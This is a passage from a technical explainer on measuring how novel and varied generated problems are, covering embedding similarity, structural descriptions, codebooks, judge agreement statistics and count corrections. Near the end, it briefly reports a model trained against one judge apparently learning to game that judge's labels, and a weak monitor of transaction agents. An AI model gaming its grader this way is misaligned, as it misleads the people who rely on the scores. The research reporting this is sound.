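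There is only weak evidence that changing the embedding model helps. Lee and colleagues tried two other general-purpose models and two built for computer code, and cosine distance still failed on the finer comparisons. In Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer's exam data, the ten best combinations of model, transcription and similarity formula had correlations between 0.177 and 0.198, too close to show which was best. The type of transcription mattered somewhat more. The best correlation was 0.142 for literal transcriptions and 0.198 for structured descriptions that spelled out the formulas, diagrams and apparent method. This suggests that rewriting items to expose their structure before embedding them may help, although the gain was small.

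Another adjustment is centring, which subtracts the set's average embedding from every vector before computing cosines. The embeddings of all the solutions to one exam problem point in roughly the same direction because they concern the same problem, and centring removes that shared part. This helped form tighter clusters in the exam data. But in the Carnot experiment it sharpened the grouping by formulation, because mostly wording remained after centring.

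Davydov and colleagues developed a more thorough calibration to compare model outputs with an entire training corpus. For each output, a fast search over embeddings retrieves the 100 closest passages. A slower model, which compares texts word by word, taking each word's context into account, then re-ranks these passages and supplies the score. The re-ranking matters because it moved the fast search's second-ranked passage to first place in over 700 cases.

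The last step is a baseline. Davydov and colleagues ran the same procedure on human writing that they knew was absent from the corpus. One might expect such text to show no similarity worth speaking of. In fact its scores rose and fell systematically with the length of the passage and with the subject, so a raw score partly reflects these. They therefore divide each score by the median for human text of the same kind and length:

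$$\text{calibrated score}=\frac{\text{raw similarity}}{\text{median similarity of comparable human text}}$$

A value above 1 means that the output is closer to the training data than fresh human writing usually is. The same comparison works for seeds. If problems from an unrelated textbook typically have a cosine similarity of 0.80 with their nearest seed, then a generated problem at 0.82 is not unusual, and a cut-off of 0.75 would reject most of the textbook's problems.

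Calibration makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't change what they measure. In one of the paper's examples, two versions of the same model solved a school problem about a car that covers 480 miles at half of 60 miles an hour. Both halved the speed and divided 480 by 30, in almost the same words. Their calibrated scores were 1.31 and 0.73, which would make one solution more derivative than human writing and the other more original. The median over many outputs is more trustworthy than any single score, and Davydov and colleagues intend the method for comparing distributions. They also had one person judge which of two answers to a question was more novel or creative, and the scores matched that person's choice in 83% of 149 cases. Comparisons between models also depend somewhat on the baseline. Most conclusions held with a different set of human answers, but two models swapped ranks.

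### What the scores are good for

Comparing word overlap takes little compute and reliably finds copies. An item that differs from another by a few words will score high on every measure in this section, and Xin found enough near-verbatim repeats across mathematics datasets to make word overlap a sensible first check. High embedding similarity is weaker evidence of copying. A and C would probably be close neighbours, so automatically deleting close neighbours would remove some genuinely new problems.

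Embeddings are more useful for choosing which pairs a judge should read. A program embeds each item once, after which comparing vectors takes very little compute. If it keeps the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 items, the judge has at most 100,000 pairs to read instead of nearly 50 million. The search for duplicates of MBPP tasks in Olmo 3's training data also had a judge label close neighbours. However, the judge never sees the pairs that the search leaves out. If D is not among A's ten nearest neighbours, nobody will find out that they are the same problem. To estimate how many duplicates the search misses, researchers can have the judge also read a random sample of distant pairs, or plant known disguised paraphrases in the set and count how many the search finds.

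The set-level scores are most useful for warning of lost variety. If a generator's Vendi score falls from one round to the next, with the same embedding model and number of items, its outputs are becoming more alike in some way worth investigating. A rise is harder to interpret, because new settings can produce it as easily as new methods. When only new settings are needed, as in a fresh version of last year's quiz, a distance score measures the change in settings quite well, but it doesn't show whether the methods stayed the same.

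The Vendi formula can also use a better similarity measure than cosine. Some researchers build the similarity table from how each item would change a model during training. If someone has labelled every item with its mechanism, each entry in the table is one when two items share a label and zero when they don't, and the score depends only on how many items carry each label. We got 1.75 for A to D this way, without embeddings, because we knew that the problem about a theatre selling tickets at two prices has the same mechanism as the one about a farm.

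## Comparing items by how they work

Problems A to D had a Vendi score of 1.75 when those with the same mechanism counted as identical, but someone had to read them to identify the matches. For a large set, a language model can read the items and write a short description of how each one works. A program or another model then compares the descriptions instead of the texts. If the descriptions leave out details like farms and theatres, those for A and D should be similar.

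Comparing whole texts can rank a near-miss above a true equivalent. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searched a collection of 117,088 problems for equivalents of 500 competition problems. The collection also held near-misses, which kept a problem's wording but changed its mathematics. When the equivalents were heavily disguised, neither of the two embedding models tested ever ranked one first, though one model placed the equivalent among the ten closest items 55% of the time and the other did so 21% of the time. In one case, a copy of the problem with a single inequality reversed had a cosine similarity of 0.860 to the original, while the true equivalent, with its variables renamed, had 0.821.

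The simplest way to describe how an item works is in a sentence. *SABER-Math* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) used a model to summarise the solutions to 283,000 school and olympiad problems as hints of at most 30 words, without the calculations. A program then measured the share of words that two hints had in common. For both A and D, a hint might read "suppose every unit is of the smaller kind, then divide the surplus by the difference". Word overlap can work on hints because they leave out the problems' stories, but it still depends on the model wording both hints alike. *SABER-Math* counted two hints as related if they shared about a fifth of their words, a low threshold chosen to get enough candidates, and left the final comparison to a judge.

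A better embedding model might achieve some of this without any description. In another test, Georgiev and colleagues rephrased 1,000 math problems and searched for the rephrasings among 71,000 documents. The best models, which had been trained on reasoning tasks, typically ranked the right document second. A general-purpose model from OpenAI typically ranked it 116th, and word overlap typically ranked it 5,505th. But the researchers planted no near-misses, so the test doesn't show whether the best models would distinguish a paraphrase from a problem with a reversed inequality.

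### Splitting an idea into parts

*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed description, developed for design ideas such as ways to clean laundry with less water. A language model first splits each idea into parts. In one idea, ultrasound shakes tiny bubbles to loosen dirt, then blown air dries the fabric. The cleaning is the *core* part because it performs the main function, and the drying is a *supporting* part.

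The model then describes the parts in three layers. The *purpose* is what a part achieves (loosening dirt), the *mechanism* is how it does so (vibration), and the *implementation* is the equipment or procedure used (an ultrasound device, microbubbles). The layers separate ideas that share equipment but work differently. For example, a second laundry idea also uses microbubbles, but its bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away.

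Following the prompt, the model writes each mechanism in two forms, one concrete and one in which role words such as "body", "medium" or "signal" replace the concrete nouns. To decide which nouns to replace, the model checks whether the sentence would still be true if a different physical thing played the same role. Replacing the nouns could make a mechanism involving rabbits and one involving expensive tickets look the same. The model also paraphrases the idea and checks that it would extract the same parts from the paraphrase.

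Next, a program embeds the entries and groups similar ones within each layer into shared *concepts*, so two entries can match even if the model worded them differently. The cut-off for grouping is the distance that 5% of the pairs in that layer fall below. An entry that lies between groups can belong to up to three concepts, with weights that add up to one.

To compare two ideas, the program matches each entry in one idea to the most similar entry in the other, averages these best matches, and repeats the process in the other direction. For layer $\ell$ of ideas $i$ and $j$,

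$$M_\ell(i\to j)=\sum_{x\in i}\hat w_x\,\max_{y\in j}\cos(x,y),\qquad S_\ell(i,j)=\frac{M_\ell(i\to j)+M_\ell(j\to i)}{2}$$

where the cosines compare the concepts that the entries $x$ and $y$ belong to. The weights $\hat w_x$ add up to one within each layer of an idea, and the core purpose and core mechanism weigh 1.25 times as much as other entries. The overall similarity is

$$S=0.2\,S_{\text{purpose}}+0.4\,S_{\text{mechanism}}+0.3\,S_{\text{implementation}}+0.1\,S_{\text{links}}$$

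The last term measures how many links between layers the two ideas share, such as the link from loosening dirt to vibration. Links that occur in many ideas count for less.

The program measures the variety of a whole set by its *coverage*. For each concept, the program finds the idea that covers it most strongly, then adds up these strengths over all concepts. A second idea with the same concepts therefore adds almost nothing. Links also count, at half weight.

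The language model reads each idea only once, so the number of calls grows with the number of ideas rather than the number of pairs. The program then compares the ideas and always gives the same answer for the same pair.

### A to D as descriptions

A model that followed these instructions well might describe the four problems like this.

| Item | Purpose | Mechanism | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
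| A | Find how many units are of the larger kind | Suppose all are of the smaller kind, then divide the surplus by the difference per unit | Chickens, rabbits, legs |
| B | As for A | As for A | Motorcycles, cars, wheels |
| C | Find how many picks guarantee enough of one kind | Take one fewer than enough of every kind, then add one | Chickens, rabbits, legs |
| D | As for A | As for A | Cheap tickets, dear tickets, dollars |

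*IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of paired science problems, formally defines when two problems match in this way. The problems must have the same type of structure, and replacing each piece of knowledge in one solution with its counterpart must produce the other solution. Replacing "a rabbit has four legs" with "an expensive ticket costs four dollars", and the fact about chickens with the one about cheap tickets, turns the solution to A into the solution to D, but no such replacement produces the solution to C.

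We can simplify the StructSim formula by treating entries as either identical or unrelated and ignoring the discount for common links. A and D match completely in purpose and mechanism, not at all in implementation, and share one link out of three, so their similarity is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1/3, or 0.63. A and C match only in implementation, so their similarity is 0.30. Coverage also correctly ranks C above D, whereas distinct-2 ranked D higher. If a set already contains A and B, adding C raises its coverage by 3.0 and adding D raises it by 1.5.

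Two problems can also match partially. The description of the problem that asks how many animals someone must pick to be sure of a rabbit would include both mechanisms, one of them shared with A. *MathNet* (2026), the benchmark that Rashid and Kellis's test is based on, calls this *resonance*, where two problems share an idea or proof strategy but are not the same. It uses *invariance* for the same problem in another form, like A and D, and *affinity* for problems that only share a subject area.

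### How StructSim compared with engineers

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four design problems, including a measuring cup for blind people and a lightweight exercise device for travellers. For each problem, GPT-5.2 wrote 100 ideas, and the researchers treated 40 of them as existing ideas. From the other 60, StructSim picked the ten that added the most coverage. A baseline picked ten by repeatedly taking the idea whose embedding was farthest from everything already in the set.

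Twelve engineers, three for each problem, rated the novelty of the picks from 1 to 5. Excluding ideas that both methods picked, StructSim's picks averaged 3.37 and the embedding picks 2.12. The engineers' ratings agreed closely, so this is good evidence that selecting by coverage worked better than selecting by embedding distance. But the engineers only rated ideas that one of the methods had picked, so we don't know how ten ideas chosen at random would have scored.

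In the second experiment, the engineers saw triples made up of a source idea and two variants, and chose the variant more similar to the source. The variants kept or changed the core mechanism, the implementation or the supporting parts. A majority of the engineers chose the same variant in 233 of the 240 triples. StructSim matched the majority's choice in 87.1% of these and the best embedding baseline in 56.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

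That baseline already used a kind of extraction. A model wrote a short description of how each idea worked, and Yang and colleagues appended its embedding to that of the full text. This did only slightly better than the full text alone, at 0.524. They didn't test the description alone, so we can't tell how much of StructSim's advantage comes from its layers and how much from discarding the original wording.

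Wording seems to explain much of the gap. When a model wrote the variants, it was instructed to use very different words from the source if the variant kept a feature, and to echo the source's words if the variant changed that feature. The table gives the results for the 212 triples on which the engineers chose the variant that was meant to be closer, and shows which variant was supposed to echo the source.

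| Closer variant | Other variant | Echoes the source | StructSim | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same core, new supporting parts | New core, same supporting parts | Closer variant | 0.970 | 0.788 |
| Same core, new implementation | New core, same implementation | Closer variant | 0.935 | 0.806 |
| Same core, same supporting parts | Same core, new supporting parts | Other variant | 0.811 | 0.135 |
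| Same core, same implementation | Same core, new implementation | Other variant | 0.686 | 0.143 |
| Same core, new implementation | New core, new implementation | Both | 0.917 | 0.972 |
| Same core, same implementation | New core, new implementation | Other variant | 0.850 | 0.600 |

Embeddings did well when the wording pointed to the right answer and badly when it was misleading. They beat StructSim when both variants echoed the source and only one kept its core mechanism. Yang and colleagues were surprised by the low embedding score in the last row, where the two variants differ most, but their wording instructions would explain it. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary text. But disguised paraphrases have misleading wording, so the harder rows are the relevant ones for detecting them.

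StructSim did worst, at 0.686, when the variants differed only in implementation. The clustering had often put the implementations of all three ideas into one concept, and the program then couldn't tell them apart. This weakness would matter to a designer choosing between two devices, but much less to someone looking for paraphrases, who wants to ignore such differences.

Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, telling a judge to pay attention to structure. They gave GPT-5.5 their definitions of purpose, mechanism and implementation and had it pick the ten most novel ideas per problem from those the engineers had rated. Its picks averaged 2.94 on the engineers' scale, compared with 2.86 when it got a plain prompt and 3.21 for StructSim's picks. The structural instructions made little difference. The differences between the judge and StructSim weren't statistically significant, so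 this is only weak evidence that StructSim is better than a judge.

### Asking every item the same questions

Purpose, mechanism and implementation suit descriptions of devices, but other kinds of text may need other categories. For *GENIE* (2026), a measure of novelty for stories, the researchers asked a model ten times which features matter in creative writing, clustered the answers, and settled on six, including plot, setting and perspective. For each writing prompt, a model then wrote roughly 17 questions, such as where the story takes place, and assigned each one to a feature.

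A model answers these questions for the new story and for every story in a reference population, and a judge rates how similar the answers are. The novelty of story $t$ on question $q$ is the average difference between its answer $a_t$ and the answers $a_p$ of the population $P$:

$$G(t,q)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl(1-\text{sim}(a_t,a_p)\bigr)$$

Each feature's score is the average over its questions. The six scores stay separate, so a reader can see when a story has an unusual setting but a stock plot.

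The researchers tested whether real changes to a story affect the scores and rewording does not. They took 100 stories and had a model change only one feature at a time, for instance by moving a market to a lunar colony. They also had each story paraphrased three times. Changing a feature raised its score by 0.38 (style) to 1.01 (perspective) standard deviations, while paraphrasing moved the scores by only 0.03 on average. Paraphrasing affected cosine distance more (0.45) than changing the plot did (0.22).

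This is encouraging, though changing one feature often changed others. A new narrator doesn't witness the same events, so a change of perspective can remove part of the plot. Changing the characters or style affected some other feature's score the most. The method also relies on the judge, whose ratings agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

The average in the formula works poorly for comparing an item with seeds, because hundreds of distant seeds can outweigh one close match. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering and scientific tasks, instead uses the distance to the closest known solution. A model first extracts each solution's core strategy into a structured form, and solutions that don't work get a novelty of zero.

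The questions must also be about the method. A and D have the same answer to "What does the solver suppose at the start?", namely that every unit is of the smaller kind. They have different answers to "What is the problem about?", and adding enough questions like that would make any paraphrase look new.

### Checking whether a theorem is new

Mathematics allows a much stricter kind of description. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, and Mathlib is its main library of proved results. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a system that translates a paper's theorems into Lean and then tries to determine whether they are new.

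Porto points out that a theorem isn't necessarily new just because Mathlib doesn't contain it. Some theorems are missing because they are trivial, like the fact that the sum of four even numbers is even, which Lean's automatic tactics can prove. Others appeared in a journal long ago and are missing only because nobody has translated them into Lean. Similarly, the farm problem with 40 heads and 100 legs isn't new just because it's missing from a seed set that contains only A.

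Porto's system therefore runs several checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. It gives six automatic tactics 10 to 30 seconds each to prove the statement. If one succeeds, the theorem is trivial.
2. It searches Mathlib for the statement.
3. If Mathlib has no match, it searches two indexes with about 17 million statements from papers and books, and discards anything later than the paper under examination. A judge labels each remaining candidate as equivalent, more general, more specialised or different.
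4. If Mathlib does contain the theorem, the system compares the two proofs, since an old theorem can have a new proof.

The last check collects the lemmas and definitions that each proof uses, leaving out Lean's basic machinery. Two proofs count as different if they share less than half of all the items they use. Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 items and counted as different. Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes shared one of two items, exactly the threshold of half, because in Lean both had become applications of the same library theorem. Porto concludes that the check compares formalisations, not the ideas behind them.

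Lean can also accept an incorrect translation. Porto tried the system on ten papers, including five that had been withdrawn because someone had already proved the result. The model produced acceptable Lean code for seven, but Porto compared the code with the papers and found only four faithful translations. One of the others kept only one direction of an equivalence. In an earlier attempt, the model had defined "congruent number" as a statement that is always true. Lean accepts such a definition because it checks that the code is consistent and has no access to the paper's intended meaning.

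The system found no earlier source for any of the withdrawn papers. Among a larger group of 26, twelve had named the work that anticipated them, but none of those works was in either index, so a better comparison method could not have found them. Missing sources are less of a problem for someone who has the whole seed set, but they are a problem again when the question is whether an item is new to a model whose training data nobody outside the company can search.

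### Where the descriptions go wrong

The comparison can only be as good as the description, and a small change to it can matter a lot. A thorough model might add a supporting part to C, in which the solver works out the number of rabbits as in A, to check that there are enough of each kind. This is defensible, but it raises the StructSim similarity of A and C from 0.30 to 0.78, above the 0.63 for A and D, so the paraphrase, D, now looks newer than C, which uses a different method.

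Missing structure causes the opposite problem. If the model overlooks a reversed inequality, it writes the same description for two different problems, and later steps can't tell them apart. Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, split arguments into premises and conclusions and compare the overlap of each. They prove that two arguments get the maximum similarity only if their premises and conclusions are logically equivalent. Their method also did better than every ordinary embedding they tried in a classification test on 1,137 arguments. But the theorem applies to the premises and conclusions after a language model has extracted them, so it can't rule out a false match if the model leaves a premise out.

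A description also tends to record a single method. If the model describes solving A with a pair of equations and solving D by supposing that every ticket was cheap, the descriptions won't match, although either method solves both. Wu and Ismaili add that a list of core principles reflects an expert's view of a physics problem, which a novice may not share. Having the model list several methods for each item would help, but would also produce more accidental matches.

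For programs, running the code can replace part of the description. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) compares algorithms by the sequence of partial solutions they produce. A recursive search and one that uses a loop can then match if they produce the same partial solutions in the same order, even though their code looks different. Some generators of mathematics problems similarly convert each problem into code that solves it.

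The layers and weights are another weak point, because people chose them by hand. Yang and colleagues present theirs as a choice of emphasis, not as the best possible values. An implementation weight of 0.3 is reasonable for engineers, who may care whether a device uses a filter or a centrifuge. For a paraphrase check, implementation is only surface detail, so its weight should probably be zero. With only purpose and mechanism, weighted in the same proportion as before, A and D score 1.00, and A and C score 0.72 even with the extra supporting part. Other projects avoid layers by listing the skills each item needs and computing the entropy of the list, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the skills.

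Finally, extraction is easier for design ideas and stories than for test items, because a design idea states how it works and a story contains its plot. A mathematics problem usually doesn't mention its method, so the model has to solve the problem before it can describe the solution. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving the model a written solution to summarise. But a generator's new problems may come with no solution or a wrong one, and the extractor is most likely to fail on the hardest problems. The engineers and annotators also judged similarity by reading, and none of them tested whether practice on one item helps anyone solve the other.

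A developer can at least test the extractor before relying on it, much as *GENIE* tested its scores. The extractor should produce the same purpose and mechanism for paraphrases of A as for A itself, but different ones for the same farm with the question from C.

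## Labelling mechanisms and estimating how many there are

Written descriptions help people compare items, but they make mechanisms hard to count. A model may describe A as "suppose they are all chickens" and D as "price every ticket at 2 dollars", and someone has to decide whether these are one mechanism or two. Labels let people make that decision once, in writing, for a whole class of items. The number of labels in use is then the number of mechanisms in the set. This count can be wrong, because labellers make mistakes and a sample misses rare mechanisms. Statisticians have methods for both problems.

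### Writing a codebook

A *codebook* is a list of labels with written rules for applying them. The entry for the mechanism that A, B and D share might read like this:

- Label: two kinds, two totals.
- Rule: the item gives the number of units and a second total, to which each kind contributes a different fixed amount per unit. It asks how many units are of one kind.
- Include: A, B, D, and A with 40 heads and 100 legs.
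- Exclude: C, which gives both totals but asks how many picks guarantee five of a kind.
- Boundary case: how many animals to pick to be sure of a rabbit. This gets two labels, this one and C's.

The boundary case is the most useful line, because most people would put B with A without any rule. To find such cases, two people can label a few dozen items before the main labelling starts and write down how they settled each disagreement.

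In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote entries like this for the solutions to 80 competition problems. One problem asks how many towers eight cubes high a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube over. Some solvers add up three cases, one for each colour of the leftover cube. Others notice that every tower matches exactly one ordering of all nine cubes, and count those orderings. The codebook lists these as two strategies, and its notes group generating-function solutions with the first because they only put the same cases into algebra.

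Solutions with several steps needed a further rule. In one problem, the solver first finds a prime number $p$ and then the smallest $m$ for which $p^2$ divides $m^4+1$. The coders labelled only the method for finding $m$, but two of the labels still seem to overlap. One strategy is called "direct lifting by binomial expansion", and the notes for another list "direct quartic lifting" among its equivalents. A coder could defend either label for some solutions, so such overlaps make a count unreliable.

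A codebook for a judge also needs a list of differences to ignore. When Lee and colleagues asked a judge to group solutions by approach, it often separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or an extra checking step. They listed these differences in the prompt, told the judge to merge groups when unsure, and had it review every pair of groups before finishing. The prompt in *FlowBalance* (2026) has a similar list, which includes variable names and the order of equivalent calculations. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) tells the judge to ignore all differences in sub-steps. Under that rule, the problem about being sure of a rabbit might get the same label as C, since finding the 12 rabbits is only a sub-step.

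### Single items, pairs or groups

A labeller can read one item and choose a label, or read two and decide whether they share a mechanism. Comparing pairs suits questions about particular items, such as whether a training problem gives away a test problem. Pair labels can also record direction, as the subset and superset labels did. However, 200 items form 19,900 pairs, so some systems that train on their own maths problems judge only a sample of the pairs.

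Verdicts on pairs can also contradict each other. A judge might match A with B and B with D, but not A with D. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use pairwise verdicts to assign texts to classes greedily. If the verdicts contradict each other, the number of classes can depend on the order in which such a procedure takes the texts.

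A third option is to show a judge many items and have it sort them into groups. Lee and colleagues did this in batches of at most eight solutions, then had the judge sort one representative from each group. The result can depend on what else is in the batch. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested this by having a model group all the proofs of a theorem and then group only some of them. The two groupings agreed on whether the proofs belonged together for about 88% of pairs, but this figure may overstate the method's reliability because most pairs may be easy to tell apart. The model worked from short summaries, and its groups became inconsistent when it got only a few keywords for each proof.

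Labelling items individually is usually the best way to count mechanisms. It takes one reading per item, and two items with the same label automatically match.

### Labelling a sample by hand

The labellers shouldn't know which items are seeds. A labeller who knows an item was generated may look harder for a resemblance, or may count a new setting as novelty. Shuffling the seeds in with the generated items, removing names and dates, and using one format throughout helps hide the source. To avoid a similar bias, the two labellers should work separately. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the raters checking a judge could see neither each other's labels nor the judge's, and they worked from the same prompt the judge received.

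Estimating how many mechanisms a generator produces requires a random sample of its output, but such a sample may contain too few true restatements or near-misses to test a judge. Lee and colleagues therefore chose two pairs with the same approach and two with different approaches for each problem.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which both people gave the same label. But two people who hardly ever use a label will agree on most items by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

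$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person had assigned the same number of each label at random. Suppose two people each mark 30 of 100 items as restatements, with 27 in common. They agree on 94 items. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%, so kappa is 0.86. Now suppose each marks only five items, with two in common. They again agree on 94 items, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.37. In this second case they disagree on six of the eight items that either of them marked, even though their raw agreement is still 94%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a real example with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

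For more than two raters, researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. If agreement is low, the usual remedy is to improve the codebook and label a fresh sample, because a judge is unlikely to get a distinction right if people can't agree on it.

### Testing a judge

Once the human labellers have settled their disagreements, the judge labels the same sample without access to their answers. This sample must be separate from any used to improve the judge's prompt, or the result will overstate the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues used a separate set to write their prompt.

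Their judge matched the settled human labels on 85% of 80 pairs, above the 80% agreement between two people, but it did poorly on the pairs they disputed. It was wrong on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both people had agreed, so it must have been wrong on 10 of the other 16, which is no better than tossing a coin. Sixteen pairs are weak evidence about hard cases in general, but the result suggests that a judge can replace people on the clear cases and that someone should still read the rest.

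Judges have done about as well in other fields. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and a judge scored the structure of 135 proposed laws. The judge's weighted kappa with the experts, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.84, and the experts' kappas with one another ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. Another useful test is to replace one person on a panel with the judge. When *DeepSurvey* (2026) did this for ratings of literature surveys, the panel's kappa fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

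A model that agrees well with human annotators on ordinary items may not do so on altered ones. The healthcare review reports that one model's checks of medical concepts agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 when the concepts had been perturbed. Disguised paraphrases and near-misses are altered items too, so a test without them would be a poor measure of agreement on the cases that matter most.

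A judge's good result can also stop holding if a model trains against that judge. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions that one judge placed in different groups, then counted approaches with a second judge not used in training. The second judge found 1.43 approaches in 16 correct solutions, compared with 1.79 after ordinary training. The first judge's count barely moved, from 1.70 to 1.66. The model had apparently learned what the first judge would label as different.

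### Strategies for competition problems

*Beyond Accuracy* (May 2026) is a good example of the whole procedure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues collected human solutions to their 80 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and sorted them into 217 families. They defined a family by the decisive move that gives a solution its form. Each label applies only within its own problem, because "casework" can mean different things in two problems.

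To test the codebook, two pairs of coders labelled the solutions to 30 problems between them. They agreed 93.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.865. These figures probably overstate their agreement a little. The coders had used different names for their strategies, so the researchers first matched these up in slots, then checked whether each coder had filled each slot. There were 180 slots, or six per problem, but the finished list has only 2.7 families per problem, so many slots must have been empty for both coders, and each of those counted as an agreement. If these 30 problems were typical, the coders found fewer than 90 strategies in total and disagreed on 12 of them, or about one in seven.

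Four leading models of the time then solved the problems, with instructions to use several distinct strategies. Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 (which was also one of the four solvers) and Gemini 3.1 Flash, matched each of the 924 resulting solutions to a family, or marked it "novel" or "uncertain". They agreed on the family 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.805. People settled the 184 cases where the coders disagreed on any label.

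People also checked 261 of the solutions on which the AI coders had agreed. Kappa was 0.793, and the human label differed in about 40 cases. These should have been the easier solutions, so agreement between two models doesn't prove that they are right. Labelling a generator's problems would also be harder, because it might need a list of dozens of mechanisms, while these coders chose among about three families.

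Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 valid strategies over the 80 problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 152, GPT-5.4 produced 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 110. All four produced fewer than the 217 in the human solutions, although each solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for a single solution. The researchers repeated the exercise twice for 20 of the problems to see whether more attempts would produce more strategies.

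| Model | Strategies after one run | After two runs | After three runs | Human strategies found, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 52 | 54 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 43 | 46 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 42 | 44 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 30 |

Summed over the four models, the cumulative totals after one, two and three runs are 144, 167 and 177, so the second run added 23 and the third only 10. These sums count a strategy once for each model that found it, so 177 is not the number of distinct strategies. Claude gained more from its third run than from its second, but the overall gains were clearly shrinking while even the best model had missed 16 of the 55 human strategies. The two reruns added only two strategies that were missing from both the human list and the first run. Rerunning the same prompt to find new mechanisms will probably show a similar decline.

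### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Suppose that a judge reads 1,000 generated items and flags 30% as restatements of a seed. On the hand-labelled sample, it caught 80% of the true restatements (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 95% of the other items (its *specificity*). If the true share of restatements is $\pi$, the judge should flag 80% of that share and 5% of the rest:

$$0.80\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)=0.30$$

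The solution is $\pi=0.25/0.75$, or 33%. In general, if the judge flags a share $p$, with sensitivity $s_e$ and specificity $s_p$, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{p+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. In the example, the judge misses about 67 restatements and wrongly flags about 33 other items, so the raw count is somewhat too low. When restatements are rare, the raw count is too high. If the same judge flagged 10% of the items, the corrected share would be 6.7%, because nearly half of the flagged items would be false alarms. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which items the judge got wrong.

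Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertain the corrected figure is. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\hat\pi)^2 s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0}+\frac{\hat\pi^2 s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of items that the judge labelled, and people labelled $m_1$ restatements and $m_0$ other items to measure its errors. With 100 of each, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 27% to 40%. Judging more items narrows it only to about five points either side, because the judge's error rates remain uncertain.

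People could have labelled 200 random items without using the judge. That would also give about 33%, give or take 6.5 points, which is practically the same precision. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that, for the same number of human labels, none of seven judges beat direct human labelling on a benchmark of chatbot answers, although a judge did on an easier benchmark. A judge is therefore most useful when a developer needs a label for every item, for example to filter a training set. To estimate the overall share of restatements, a modest random sample and two careful readers may be enough.

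The correction fails if the judge is too weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to scale up. If such a judge finds no restatements, that is very weak evidence that there are none.

It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new items as on the hand-labelled ones. For example, two generators might each restate a seed a third of the time, but the second might disguise its restatements better, so that the judge catches 50% of them instead of 80%. The judge would flag 20% of the second generator's items. Correcting that figure with the first generator's error rates would still give 20% rather than a third, so the second generator would wrongly appear to produce more novel items.

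Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of problem in real data. He used the quantity $s_e+s_p-1$, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Using the same error rates for two models could even give a confident comparison in the wrong direction. He recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, which for synthetic data means hand-labelling a sample from each generator.

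The hand-labelled items should be representative even within one generator's output. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that error rates from a convenience sample can mislead when some items are harder to judge than others. If the test deliberately includes many near-misses, its error rates need reweighting before they go into the formula.

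Pairs need special care because most of them don't match. If 5% of pairs share a mechanism, the judge in the example would be wrong about more than half of the pairs it flagged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a better judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. On a hand-labelled sample, it caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and cleared 91 of 94 others, and the researchers used these rates to correct its counts over 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs matched comments from two human reviewers, but the sample included no pairs of that kind, so the researchers acknowledge that they had to assume the same error rates applied.

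### Mechanisms that the sample missed

Even a correct count of the mechanisms in a sample is too low for the generator as a whole. Suppose people label a random sample of 200 generated items and find 31 mechanisms, 12 of which occur once and six twice. The 12 mechanisms that occur only once suggest that there are more to find. If every mechanism had occurred ten times, a new one in the next item would be surprising.

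The *Good–Turing estimate* makes this exact. If $f_1$ mechanisms occur once among $n$ items, the chance that the next item has an unseen mechanism is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{12}{200}=6\%$$

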